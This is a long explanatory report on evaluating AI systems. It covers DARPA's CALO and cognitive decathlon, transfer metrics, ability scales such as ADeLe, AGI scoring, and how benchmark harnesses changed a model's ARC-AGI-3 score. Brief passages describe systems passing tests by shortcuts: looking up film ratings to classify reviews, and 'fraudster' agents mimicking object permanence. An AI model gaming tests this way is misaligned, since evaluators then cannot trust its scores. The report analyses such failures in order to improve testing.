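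Engineers can usually test ordinary software without a complete list of its uses. People plan weddings and run banks with spreadsheets, but the addition function has the same specification in both cases, so engineers can test it once. They can read the code to see which inputs it handles the same way. When a calculation goes wrong, they can usually repeat the error, trace it to a line and test the repair. Large programs also contain faults that appear only in rare combinations and take months to find, so the advantage over language models is one of degree. But a language model has no separate function for customs rules that engineers could inspect and then leave alone.

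A short test of a person relies on extensive prior knowledge about people. A driving examiner already knows that the candidate can tell a child from a shadow, does not want to crash and will probably drive tomorrow much as they did today. Generations of experience with other drivers also help the examiner infer from a few streets how the candidate will drive elsewhere. A language model can write a competent legal summary and then fail at something a ten-year-old finds easy, so an examiner has less reason to assume that success on one task implies success on similar tasks. Experience with these systems may make that assumption safer, although each new model makes some of that experience less relevant.

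Society also relies on much more than the test when it approves a person. A licence covers only certain work, so a surgeon's does not permit flying an aircraft. New employees usually start with small responsibilities and a supervisor, and they can lose their jobs or face a court if they are careless. An army could similarly give its assistant a limited role and have an officer approve each plan. The comparison with people is reasonable when used this way, and approving the assistant on these terms would resemble the narrow claims that Richard and colleagues think testers could support.

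The supervision would need testing too. People who monitor a system that is nearly always right tend to pay less attention to it, and may be slow to step in when it fails. If an officer approves every plan the assistant proposes, the plans may be good or the officer may have stopped reading them. The risk is larger when an army runs the same model in hundreds of offices, because a fault in the model can appear in all of them on the same day, whereas a careless clerk affects only one.

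## How have builders of cognitive systems tested their own work?

Builders of cognitive systems have mostly tested each system by comparing it either with a copy of itself that could not learn or with a person, often a small child. Much of this work took place in programmes funded by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, long before general-purpose language models were commercially available.

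### CALO with and without learning

In the 2000s, DARPA paid for an office assistant that would learn its user's habits. DARPA's *Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL)* describes a cognitive system as one that can reason, learn from experience, take instruction, explain and reflect on what it is doing, and cope with surprise. One of the programme's two main projects was CALO, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes, led by the research institute SRI International. SRI's *Artificial intelligence* says the programme lasted five years, cost $150 million and involved more than 300 researchers. Apple's Siri began as a spin-out from the work.

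The assistant had to learn "in the wild", which Robinson explains in *Virtual Assistant Era Looms* as learning from its surroundings without help from programmers. An ordinary test of skill couldn't show whether it had done so, because a developer could have entered the right answers beforehand. The evaluators needed to find out how much of the assistant's performance came from learning.

CALO's calendar component, PTIME, learned each user's scheduling preferences. A user typed a request, such as a meeting with two colleagues next Tuesday afternoon. PTIME turned it into constraints, some of which it could relax, and typically offered about ten possible schedules. When the user picked one, PTIME compared it with the rejected options and updated its model of that user's preferences.

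For CALO's annual test, an independent evaluator wrote question templates, about 60 of them on time management, and showed them to the developers. One template asked CALO to rank several times by how well they suited a given meeting. Staff then used CALO for a week, doing realistic work in a dedicated room. Afterwards the evaluator chose some of the templates, filled each in with three cases from that week, and put the questions to two versions of the system. One version had kept what it learned during the week, while the team had removed all learning from the other, the baseline, by a procedure the evaluator had approved.

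Each answer earned between 0 and 4 points. For the ranking question, an arbitrator who could see everyone's calendars and preferences produced the correct order, and the evaluator compared CALO's order with the arbitrator's using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so it ranges from −1 to 1. The score was 2 × (tau + 1). Five meeting times form ten pairs, so if CALO ordered eight pairs correctly and two wrongly, tau was 0.6 and the score was 3.2.

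The design had several strengths. The two versions used the same code, questions and week of data, so a difference in their results was good evidence about learning. The developers knew the templates in advance but not the cases, and someone outside the team set the answers.

The scoring was weaker, as the team later acknowledged. A random ranking has an average tau of zero, which earns 2 points out of 4, so a baseline that had learned nothing would average half marks, and learning could add only 2 points. Multiple-choice questions had a similar fault. If two answers are equally likely to be correct and the baseline always picks the first, it has a 3/8 chance of getting exactly two of three cases right and a 1/8 chance of getting all three. Half the time, then, it earns at least two thirds of the marks, which was above the target for the learning version.

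The evaluator also judged difficulty by what a human office assistant would find hard, which is a poor guide to what is hard for software. The test could not isolate learning from the rest of the program. When other components used too much memory, CALO slowed down and people had less chance to teach it. The participants came from the team's own institution, for legal reasons. The evaluator and the sponsor's monitors still accepted the results as valid.

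### Learning is not the same as usefulness

A perfect score on that test would not have shown whether anyone should use the assistant. In *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant*, a short retrospective on PTIME, Yorke-Smith (2018) concedes that the CALO evaluation focused too little on usefulness and usability. He argues that when testers cannot reproduce in a laboratory what affects people's behavior, they must put such a system into real use. He also warns that a result for the whole system can mislead testers about one component, and that a result for one component can mislead them about the whole system.

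The evaluation of RADAR, PAL's other main project, came closer to measuring usefulness. RADAR helped a person handle a large volume of e-mail during a crisis. *Evaluation of an Integrated Multi-Task Machine Learning System* (2007) describes a large study in which separate groups of people used conventional tools, RADAR without learning, or RADAR with learning. Learning improved overall performance.

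The group with conventional tools makes this a better test for a buyer, because comparing only the two versions of RADAR could overstate the benefit. Suppose people finish 50 tasks with ordinary e-mail, 45 with RADAR when its learning is off, and 60 when it is on. Learning adds 15 tasks, but the buyer gains only 10 over ordinary e-mail, because the new software itself slows people down.

The US Navy accepts software that meets documented requirements, but an assistant that learns on the job may not meet them until some time after installation. Lange, Carlin and colleagues (2007), in *PAL Boot Camp*, suggested first training the assistant in simulated military operations, as the services train recruits, and measuring its performance before release. They expected a team's performance to fall when an assistant arrived, because teaching it takes time. The team's performance might then recover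 and pass its old level, or the user might give up on the assistant, or keep using it while the work got steadily worse.

The researchers simulated an assistant, its tasks and its user to find out how much preparation the assistant would need. They varied how much of the relevant knowledge the assistant started with, from none to all of it, and programmed ten ways for a user to divide time between working and teaching. Starting knowledge accounted for about 43 percent of the variation in results in one analysis, and the user's strategy accounted for about 76 percent in another. The best strategy was to use any time the assistant saved to teach it more. With weaker strategies, the assistant seemed to need 20 to 30 percent of the knowledge at the start to keep the user from abandoning it.

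These thresholds describe simulated people, so the Navy could not have used them as acceptance criteria. Lange and colleagues thought the findings would probably hold across many environments because task complexity made little difference in the simulations, but all those environments came from the same model. Their finding about users is more persuasive, at least as a warning. If success depends that heavily on how a person works with the assistant, testing the software alone will miss much of what determines success.

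### The cognitive decathlon

DARPA's programme on Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA) had a broader aim, to build an embodied agent that people could teach as they teach one another, so it needed a broader test. Shane Mueller, a psychologist who worked on the programme, started from the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. His 2008 conference paper, *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?*, breaks that test into three choices: the kind of behaviour to compare, whose behaviour to compare it with, and how close the match must be.

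He chose a typical two-year-old for the comparison. A child of that age can name pictures, find hidden objects, climb, and solve simple problems with tools, and developmental psychologists have recorded when these skills appear. The resulting "cognitive decathlon" had about 20 tasks in six groups, covering vision, search and navigation, hand control, memory and categories, language, and simple movement. The agent would have a robot body or a body in a realistic virtual world.

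In one task the agent hears "Find the targets" and has to visit every light in a room by a short route. Each light goes out when the agent reaches it. This is a version of the travelling salesman problem, where the number of possible routes grows so quickly that checking them all soon becomes impossible. People's routes are typically only about 5 percent longer than the shortest one, and their solving time grows roughly in line with the number of stops.

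An agent could match that route length without solving the problem as a person does, since ordinary software has quick methods for finding good routes. Mueller's third choice deals with this. At the level he calls competence, the agent only has to do the task about as well as the target. For resemblance, it must also show the main human patterns, such as taking longer in the same places and making similar errors. Stricter levels require behaviour that an observer could not tell apart from human data, or the same spread of results as a group of people. The plan was to begin with competence and ask for resemblance later. The stricter levels are useful when a machine has to stand in for a human opponent in training, but an army buying a logistics assistant would not need it to reproduce human errors.

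The decathlon was one of three planned sets of assessments. The second, "challenge scenarios", would require the whole agent to handle complex problems, so that a team could not win with a collection of specialised programs. The third would check whether the agent's computation resembled the brain's. Route Fifty's *No robot left behind?* (2007) reported that the research might lead to a Grand Challenge between rival brain-like systems. DARPA did not fund the later phases, no Grand Challenge followed, and no agent built for the programme took the decathlon.

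Many of the test's tasks survived in PEBL, Mueller's software for running psychology experiments. *A Partial Implementation of the BICA Cognitive Decathlon* (Mueller, 2010) describes these tasks, which researchers could now run on both people and machines. By then Simpson and Twardy, in *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon*, had compared the tasks with a standard model of human intelligence and proposed additional tests for abilities the tasks did not cover. But nobody could find out whether an agent that did well on the tasks would also do well at anything else, because there were no agents to test.

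MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, had a different proposal for DARPA's cognitive systems office. It suggested that a system should take the SAT, the American university entrance exam, and match the median student. Its investigators thought the exam required many of the capabilities the office wanted. The proposal had something like a trial in 2023, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored near the 90th percentile, but researchers went on arguing about whether such models could reason.

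### Comparing systems that take different inputs

In *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems* (2009), John Laird, one of the creators of the Soar architecture, and three colleagues first consider what a researcher is claiming about a system, then how to test it. Researchers need a different experiment for each kind of claim, such as that a system does something no earlier system could do, that a change to the system improved it, or that it outperforms a rival.

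The claim that a system outperforms a rival is especially hard to test. One architecture might accept statements such as "the door is open and two metres ahead", while another accepts camera images. If testers supply statements, the first system doesn't have to interpret images, and the second may be unable to use the input. If they supply images, someone has to build a vision component for the first system, and that component may cause a poor score. The systems may also start with different knowledge, because each team has entered its own, so one could win simply because its programmers were more diligent.

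Testing a change to one system avoids most of these problems, because both versions take the same input and start with the same knowledge. CALO's evaluators tested their system this way. But such a test can't show which of two products to buy. Models that accept ordinary text and images have made it easier to compare different systems, although the tools and instructions around each model can still differ.

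Three years later, Sam Adams, Ben Goertzel and ten other researchers published *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). They proposed seven scenarios as milestones, including ones in which a system would learn unfamiliar video games, go through preschool, or walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. Using several scenarios is sensible, because a single one encourages teams to build a system specialized for it. But it also compounds the problem that Laird's group had described. A program that plays video games can't make coffee without a robot body, and a robot that fails to make coffee may have an excellent planner but a bad gripper.

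Adams later returned to the idea with Banavar and Campbell. *I-athlon* proposes another series of events modelled on the decathlon, with automated and objective scoring where possible. They wanted a test that could measure gradual progress, which a pass-or-fail imitation game does badly. All of these were designs for tests, and none came with evidence that a score would predict how a system performed elsewhere.

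### Measuring transfer and forgetting

DARPA returned to research on learning in 2017 with its Lifelong Learning Machines programme. Neural networks often lose an old skill when they learn a new one, and the programme aimed to develop systems that could keep learning without this loss. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes the measures developed in the programme and applies them to five systems.

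One of these measures, forward transfer, shows whether learning one task helps with another that the system has not yet practised. Testers measure performance on task B, train the system only on task A, and then measure B again. In its ratio form,

forward transfer = performance on B after training on A / performance on B before training on A

Suppose a system that drives a simulated car completes 40 of 100 routes on wet roads. After training only on dry roads, it completes 50 of the wet routes, so forward transfer is 50/40, or 1.25. A value above 1 means the earlier training helped. Backward transfer measures how later training affects performance on an earlier task. If the system then trains on wet roads and its success on dry ones falls from 90 routes to 72, backward transfer is 72/90, or 0.8, which shows forgetting.

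Forward transfer can mislead because it is a ratio. A system that goes from 2 successful routes to 4 scores 2.0 but is still useless in the rain, while one that goes from 80 to 88 scores only 1.1. Small samples can also mislead. If the routes are independent and training made no difference, two sets of 100 routes would still differ by ten or more successes about 15 percent of the time.

The researchers therefore report several measures together, including how well a system maintains its performance, how quickly it learns, and how it compares with a system trained on one task only. Comparing these measures exposes trade-offs, since a system that retains old skills well may be slow to learn new ones. The formulas work for any system that testers can score repeatedly, so they are easier to reuse after the programme ends than CALO's questions about one week's meetings. But the same flexibility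 means that forward transfer from dry roads to wet ones cannot be compared with transfer between two video games, and that a team can raise its score by choosing similar tasks.

### The Tong Test

An ambitious recent attempt comes from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose director, Zhu Songchun, is among the critics of language models. In "The Tong Test" (2024), Zhu, Peng Yujia and colleagues argue that an agent shows general intelligence by how it deals with a physical and social world. They therefore propose testing agents in a simulated world, where software can generate unlimited tasks. This should make it harder to prepare for particular tasks.

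The test has five levels and scores both abilities and values. The abilities include vision, language, movement and learning. Values, in this scheme, are what drives an agent to act without being ordered to, and they range from its own basic needs to concern for other people. For example, an agent might see spilt milk and fetch a cloth without being asked. Few other tests cover the tasks a system sets itself, although an assistant that chooses its own intermediate goals needs this scrutiny.

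Scoring it is difficult. The agent may fetch the cloth because it has inferred that someone could slip, or because its developers gave it a preference for clean floors. Testers can vary the scene to tell which, for instance by putting the milk where nobody walks, but they must first decide which response is better. Reasonable people will disagree about that more often than about whether a box contains a lorry.

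In January 2024 the institute presented Tong Tong, a virtual girl, and said she behaved like a child of three or four. It put a second version, presented in 2025, at five or six. To support these claims, the institute would need scores from real children on equivalent tasks and an account of how it combined abilities that develop at different rates. An agent with a six-year-old's vocabulary and a toddler's grasp of other people's beliefs is not equivalent to a four-year-old. No outside laboratory appears to have reproduced either result. The institute designed both the agent and the test, whereas CALO's developers at least had to satisfy an independent evaluator.

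### Too few systems to validate a test

None of these efforts produced a validated test, mainly because researchers had too few comparable systems. Showing that a test predicts usefulness requires scoring many different systems, putting them all to work, and checking whether the high scorers helped people more. CALO's evaluators had two versions of one assistant, and the decathlon had no agents. The lifelong-learning researchers had five systems, but could not rank them because the systems did not share a common set of tasks. Such a study is now feasible because dozens of general-purpose models accept the same requests.

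The method used for CALO is worth copying. An army could give its logistics assistant the same hundred requests twice, once with the notes it has built up over six months and once with an empty memory, and have officers judge the plans without knowing which are which. If the plans made with notes are worse, the army should find out what is in the notes before anyone relies on them. If they are better, the army could add a third set of plans, made by officers using their existing software, to find out whether the assistant is worth having.

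## Can tests of separate abilities predict performance on new tasks?

Tests of separate abilities can predict fairly well which questions a language model will answer correctly on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. This is true even for some benchmarks that are new to the predictor. It is much less clear that the approach would work for a job such as planning a hospital move.

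The approach comes from psychology. An employer who can't try out every applicant in every job can test applicants on a few abilities, work out how much of each ability each job requires, and compare the two. For the army's logistics assistant, testers would measure abilities such as calculating and noticing missing information, then rate how much of each ability a request requires.

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) uses mazes to show how testing abilities differs from ordinary testing. An ordinary test might show that a system solved 80 percent of the mazes, but that score would drop if the testers added harder ones. An ability test finds the largest maze the system can reliably solve, which stays the same whatever mix of mazes the testers use. A buyer who knows the size of their own maze can use the second result, but not the first, to predict whether the system will solve it.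 Earlier projects such as the cognitive decathlon also started from a list of abilities, but Burden objects that they had no way to predict performance from those abilities.

### A test can predict without measuring the right ability

Construct validity concerns whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, and predictive validity concerns whether its scores predict later performance. Burden, like many psychologists, defines construct validity broadly enough to include predictive validity. In the narrower sense used here, a test can have either one without the other.

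Burden gives an example from HELM, a large collection of tests for language models, which uses only film reviews to check whether a model can tell favourable text from unfavourable text. A system could score well without understanding the reviews by looking up each film's average rating online and answering "favourable" if the rating is high. Its score would still predict how well it classifies other reviews of well-known films, so the test has predictive validity for that job. But the test lacks construct validity as a measure of understanding opinions, and the same system could not classify a complaint about a hotel. HELM partly guards against such tricks by including altered reviews, in which a small change reverses the verdict.

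The opposite case is more familiar. A good vocabulary test measures vocabulary, but it doesn't predict which army drivers will brake in time.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how carefully researchers address validity when building language-model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. About 78 percent of these defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were of concepts whose meaning researchers dispute, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. Only 53 percent presented evidence of construct validity, and 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

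At least 27 percent of the reviewed tests took some of their questions from data that was easy to obtain. The reviewers give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score would be a poor guide to how a model handles larger numbers, such as when a logistics officer needs fuel totals for 340 lorries.

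The percentages are approximate because experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review covered academic papers, and companies' private tests may be better or worse.

### From ability and difficulty to a probability

Item response theory, which psychologists use to design and score exams, turns ability and difficulty into a chance of success. A common version is

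P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

where P is the probability of a correct answer and a determines how sharply the question separates weaker test-takers from stronger ones. If ability equals difficulty, P is 50 percent. With a = 1, an ability of 2 and a difficulty of 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so P is 1/1.37, or 73 percent. With a = 3, the same gap between ability and difficulty gives 95 percent.

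Suppose the reasoning in a hospital move has a difficulty of 1 and the assistant's reasoning ability is 2. The move also requires noticing that a road report is out of date, which has a difficulty of 5, and the assistant's ability to notice such things is 0. Its chance of noticing is 1/(1 + exp(5)), or 0.7 percent. If a good plan requires both and the two are independent, the chances multiply, and the assistant succeeds about 0.5 percent of the time.

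A tester who used a single score would miss this. The two abilities average 1 and the two difficulties average 3, so the formula predicts success 12 percent of the time, while the real chance is 0.5 percent. The error grows if the developer then improves the assistant's reasoning from 2 to 6. Average ability rises to 3 and the predicted chance to 50 percent, but the real chance rises only to 0.7 percent because the assistant still overlooks the old report.

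Testers also have to find out how difficult each question is, usually by counting how many test-takers get it wrong. This works for people, who form a large and fairly stable population. Burden points out that AI systems are few and constantly changing, so the difficulties may change with each new generation. The formula also assumes that everyone finds the same questions hard. This may not be true even of people, since someone from Paris and someone from Lima would probably disagree about which capital cities are easy to name.

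### Measurement layouts

The RECOG-AI project developed a way to estimate a system's abilities without comparing it with other systems. Testers draw a diagram, called a measurement layout, that links a task's features and a system's abilities to success or failure, with a formula for each link. They run the system on many varied tasks and use Bayesian statistics to infer its likely abilities from the results. They can then use the same diagram to predict its performance on a new task.

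Varied tasks help testers work out why an agent failed. If an agent fails to find a reward behind a wall, it may have forgotten which wall, been unable to get there, or lacked object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist. If it does well on other tasks that demand good memory and navigation, a lack of object permanence becomes more likely.

Burden, Voudouris and colleagues first tried this in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), using 68 entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which software agents search a simulated arena for a reward. Their layout had two abilities, navigation and vision, plus any bias towards left or right and a level of random noise. An agent must both see the reward and reach it, so they multiplied the two chances, as in the hospital example. They then predicted the results on a fifth of the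 69 tasks, which they had set aside. For agents that succeeded between 20 and 70 percent of the time, the layout gave better predictions than the agent's overall success rate did. Agents outside that range passed or failed so consistently that there was little left to predict.

Nobody knew the true abilities of those entrants, so the researchers split into two teams for a second experiment. One team invented 30 agents with known strengths and weaknesses and simulated their results on tests of object permanence. The other team saw only the results and had to work out what each agent could do. It described about 75 percent of the agents correctly, and did especially well with those that had a single specific weakness.

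Using the layout, the second team did not detect the "fraudsters", agents that imitated object permanence with a simple rule such as going to the place where the reward was last visible. The team also wrongly concluded that another agent lacked object permanence, because that agent could find hidden objects only in tasks that used cups and the layout had no entry for the type of task. Even so, the layout consistently predicted success on new tasks better than overall success rates did. A predictor can therefore be useful even if it gives the wrong reason for a system's success.

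Testers can find only the abilities they thought to include. To build a layout for hospital moves, they have to know what makes a move difficult. Burden and colleagues consider this need for detailed knowledge of the field the biggest obstacle to using their method.

### Eighteen scales for language models

Burden and some of his colleagues later joined a larger team that tried to write scales general enough for any text task. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) define 18 of them. Eleven describe cognitive abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five describe fields of knowledge. The remaining two rate how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above".

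In a well-known puzzle, for example, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Task length has its own scale because mistakes accumulate. A model that gets each of ten easy sums right 95 percent of the time will get all ten right only about 60 percent of the time.

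The team had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On average, its ratings correlated at 0.86 with the ratings that five people agreed on. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models and defined a model's ability on each scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. A model with an ability of 4 gets half of level-4 questions wrong, so people can't rely on it for those questions.

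Comparing a system's ability ratings with a question's demand ratings can explain a failure as well as predict it. If a system's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because its second ability is too low.

For their main predictions, the researchers trained a separate statistical model, or predictor, for each language model. Each predictor estimated the chance of a correct answer from a question's 18 ratings and a measure of how easy the answer was to guess. The researchers evaluated the predictors by AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the language model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

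The predictors' average score, weighted towards the stronger language models, was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks. The average was 0.81 when the researchers withheld whole tasks from training and 0.75 when they withheld whole benchmarks. A language model that they fine-tuned to make the same predictions also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but only 0.69 on withheld benchmarks. The ratings therefore seem to capture information that helps predict performance on unfamiliar questions.

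The decline was larger for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on withheld benchmarks. o1 gets about 16 percent of the questions wrong. If the predictor's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, someone who checked the fifth of o1's answers rated riskiest would catch about six in ten errors on familiar tasks but only about four in ten on a new benchmark. The researchers attribute the decline to gaps in their set of questions, especially a shortage of very hard ones, and expect a more varied set to improve the predictions.

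The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. *ADeLe*, a summary from Microsoft, one of the institutions behind the study, reports about 88 percent accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. For predictions of GPT-4o's performance, the preprint reports an AUROC of 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.85 on withheld tasks, so the 88 percent may be the AUROC for familiar tasks rather than an accuracy. Accuracy alone can also mislead. Because o1 answered 84 percent of the questions correctly, a predictor that always forecast success would be 84 percent accurate without identifying any failures.

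The ratings can also be used to check construct validity. The ADeLe Team, which developed the scales, compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with those their questions tested. The best overlap was 40 percent, and nine benchmarks had none. This is a strict standard, because in the preprint a benchmark also falls short if its questions cover too narrow a range of difficulty. But the low overlap helps explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90 percent on one reasoning test and below 15 percent on a more demanding one.

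*Scales++* (2025) reuses 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions but doesn't repeat the prediction experiment. An independent replication would be valuable, because the same team wrote the scales, selected the questions and trained the predictors.

### A percentage score for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses ability tests for a different purpose, to measure how close a model is to AGI. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading account of how human mental abilities group together, and scores each out of 10.

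| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are now old, so the profile is more useful as an example of uneven abilities than the totals are as a guide to current AI. The final score is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one area can make up for a complete absence of ability in another (*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, 2025). In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a system could earn 9 points for speed while being unable to retain anything new between sessions, and he doubts that such a system should be called generally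 intelligent. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero because a zero in any area makes the whole score zero.

Neither average would help the army much. The assistant may not need long-term storage to draft a single road move, but it does need that storage to remember next month that a depot ran out of fuel. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the score covers many areas of ability without requiring a system to transfer its skills to unfamiliar conditions. The list also leaves out six physical or sensory abilities that psychologists recognise in people, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026).

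Google DeepMind released a cognitive taxonomy in March 2026. The ADeLe Team, which is promoting a rival method, considers it better grounded than the ten-ability definition, but argues that neither can predict performance well without general scales for rating tasks. The team also discusses scales that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, published in 2025. Experts use judgement to assign AI systems levels on these scales, instead of calculating the levels from test results.

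### Do abilities group together in machines as they do in people?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use factor analysis to look for the abilities behind this pattern. In the simplest version, a score x on one test is

x = λf + e

where f is the person's level of the underlying ability, λ is how strongly the test depends on it, and e covers everything else, including luck. Tests that depend on the same ability should produce scores that rise and fall together.

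*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this reasoning to benchmarks. If several mathematics benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others, which is called convergent validity. Their mathematics scores should correlate less with their scores on tests of other abilities, which is called discriminant validity.

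A test that predicts how well people do on other tasks may not do the same for machines. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete a pattern of symbols, is a good measure of how well a person deals with new problems. Burden points out that computer programs were already beating most people at it in the 1990s. Engineers had translated the puzzles into a form the programs could use, so a high score didn't show that the programs could cope with anything else.

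Some experiments depend even more on the kind of mind they were designed to study. Newly hatched chicks become attached to an object and follow it, and researchers used this instinct to show that chicks a few days old know that a hidden object still exists. AI systems have no such instinct, so testers would have to build in a substitute before running the same experiment.

Factor analysis of language models has given inconsistent results. The ADeLe Team cites one study that found three underlying abilities, another that found one, and an analysis by the research group Epoch AI that found two. The team attributes this to changing populations of models and a narrow choice of tests. An ability that every model shares can't appear as a factor, because it explains none of the differences between them. For example, if all the models in a study read English well, reading won't appear as a factor,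 even though a model that couldn't read English would fail almost every question.

GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage. That combination would be very unusual in a person, so designers of human tests have little reason to allow for it. This is a serious objection to using a human-style ability score to summarize what a machine can do.

The objection is weaker when the scores are used for prediction. Zhou and colleagues fix their scales in advance, predict answers to withheld questions and count the errors. None of this requires a model to think as people do. If the predictions are accurate, a buyer can use them without settling what reasoning is. The scales also avoid one of the main weaknesses of factor analysis, because a model's ability ratings don't change when another company releases a better model.

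However, the team found that six of the scales predicted nearly as well as the full set. It also concluded that the initial choice of scales matters little, as long as researchers then check which ones predict performance. This makes the method more robust, but it weakens the evidence that the 18 scales describe the real structure of a model's abilities, since other lists might predict just as well. That is a problem for a developer who needs the right explanation to know what to repair, but less so for someone who only needs a good forecast to decide which answers to check.

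### Prediction outside benchmarks

Even the withheld benchmarks consisted of text questions that software could grade, and the researchers had selected them in the same way as the rest. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of their questions call for interaction or changing plans, and their scales leave out images and robots. The Animal-AI agents did act, but only in a small simulated world with an obvious goal. None of these experiments tested whether ability scores could predict how useful an assistant would be to people at work. This gap is common in AI testing, and Bean and colleagues found that only 31 percent of benchmark papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

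The scales also need to be extended for newer models. The strongest of the 15 models tested was o1, and the best of them already answered a good share of level-5 questions correctly. Newer models are far more capable, so many of the questions would no longer show where they fail. The researchers propose a second set of scales running from 5 to 10. Updating the predictions for a new model should take less work than extending the scales, since running the questions and grading the answers is automatic and training a predictor took about four seconds on a laptop chip. This would help an army that needs an hour of an officer's time to judge each plan, provided the predictions held for its own work.

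It could find out by rating 500 real requests to the logistics assistant, recording the predicted chance of success for each, and then having officers judge the plans without seeing the predictions. It would probably have to add scales for abilities the benchmarks rarely test, such as noticing stale information or keeping track of permissions over many steps. The predictions should also be more accurate than those from a simpler method, such as asking an experienced officer which requests look risky. But if the assistant fails only 2 percent of the time, 500 requests will produce about ten failures, too few to show reliably whether the predictor can recognise the next one.

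## What do benchmark scores and task-length measurements establish?

A benchmark score establishes how often one model, running in one harness, gave answers that a scoring rule accepted on a fixed set of tasks. Most readers want to know something else, such as whether the model can program or whether it would save their staff time. To infer this from the score, they must assume that the tasks are sound, that the model had not already seen the answers, that the harness resembles their own, and that the tasks resemble their work. Each of these assumptions has recently failed in at least one well-known test.

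Task-length measurements express a model's ability in human working time, which makes the results easier to picture. They depend on the same assumptions as benchmark scores, plus a few more.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a way to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game.

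In September 2026 the foundation published two results on the same day for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent in the Standard harness and 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer designed, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

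The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9 percent run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

The two scores measure different things, so neither is the true one. The Standard harness lets ARC Prize compare companies on equal terms, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter shows what the model can do with its developer's memory features switched on. An army that bought Astra because of its higher score, then ran it in software that discards the hidden reasoning after each request, might get much worse results than it expected.

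Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's score of 99.9 percent circulated alongside 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW had published the comparison itself. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

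OpenAI had already complained that the official harness understated Sol's ability. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the two settings, which keep the model's reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but its complaint was reasonable, and ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of result, clearly labeled.

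A harness can also give a model tools. In a third setup, Astra could write and run code, and it wrote maze solvers and other small programs for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no code interpreter.

### Faulty questions and remembered answers

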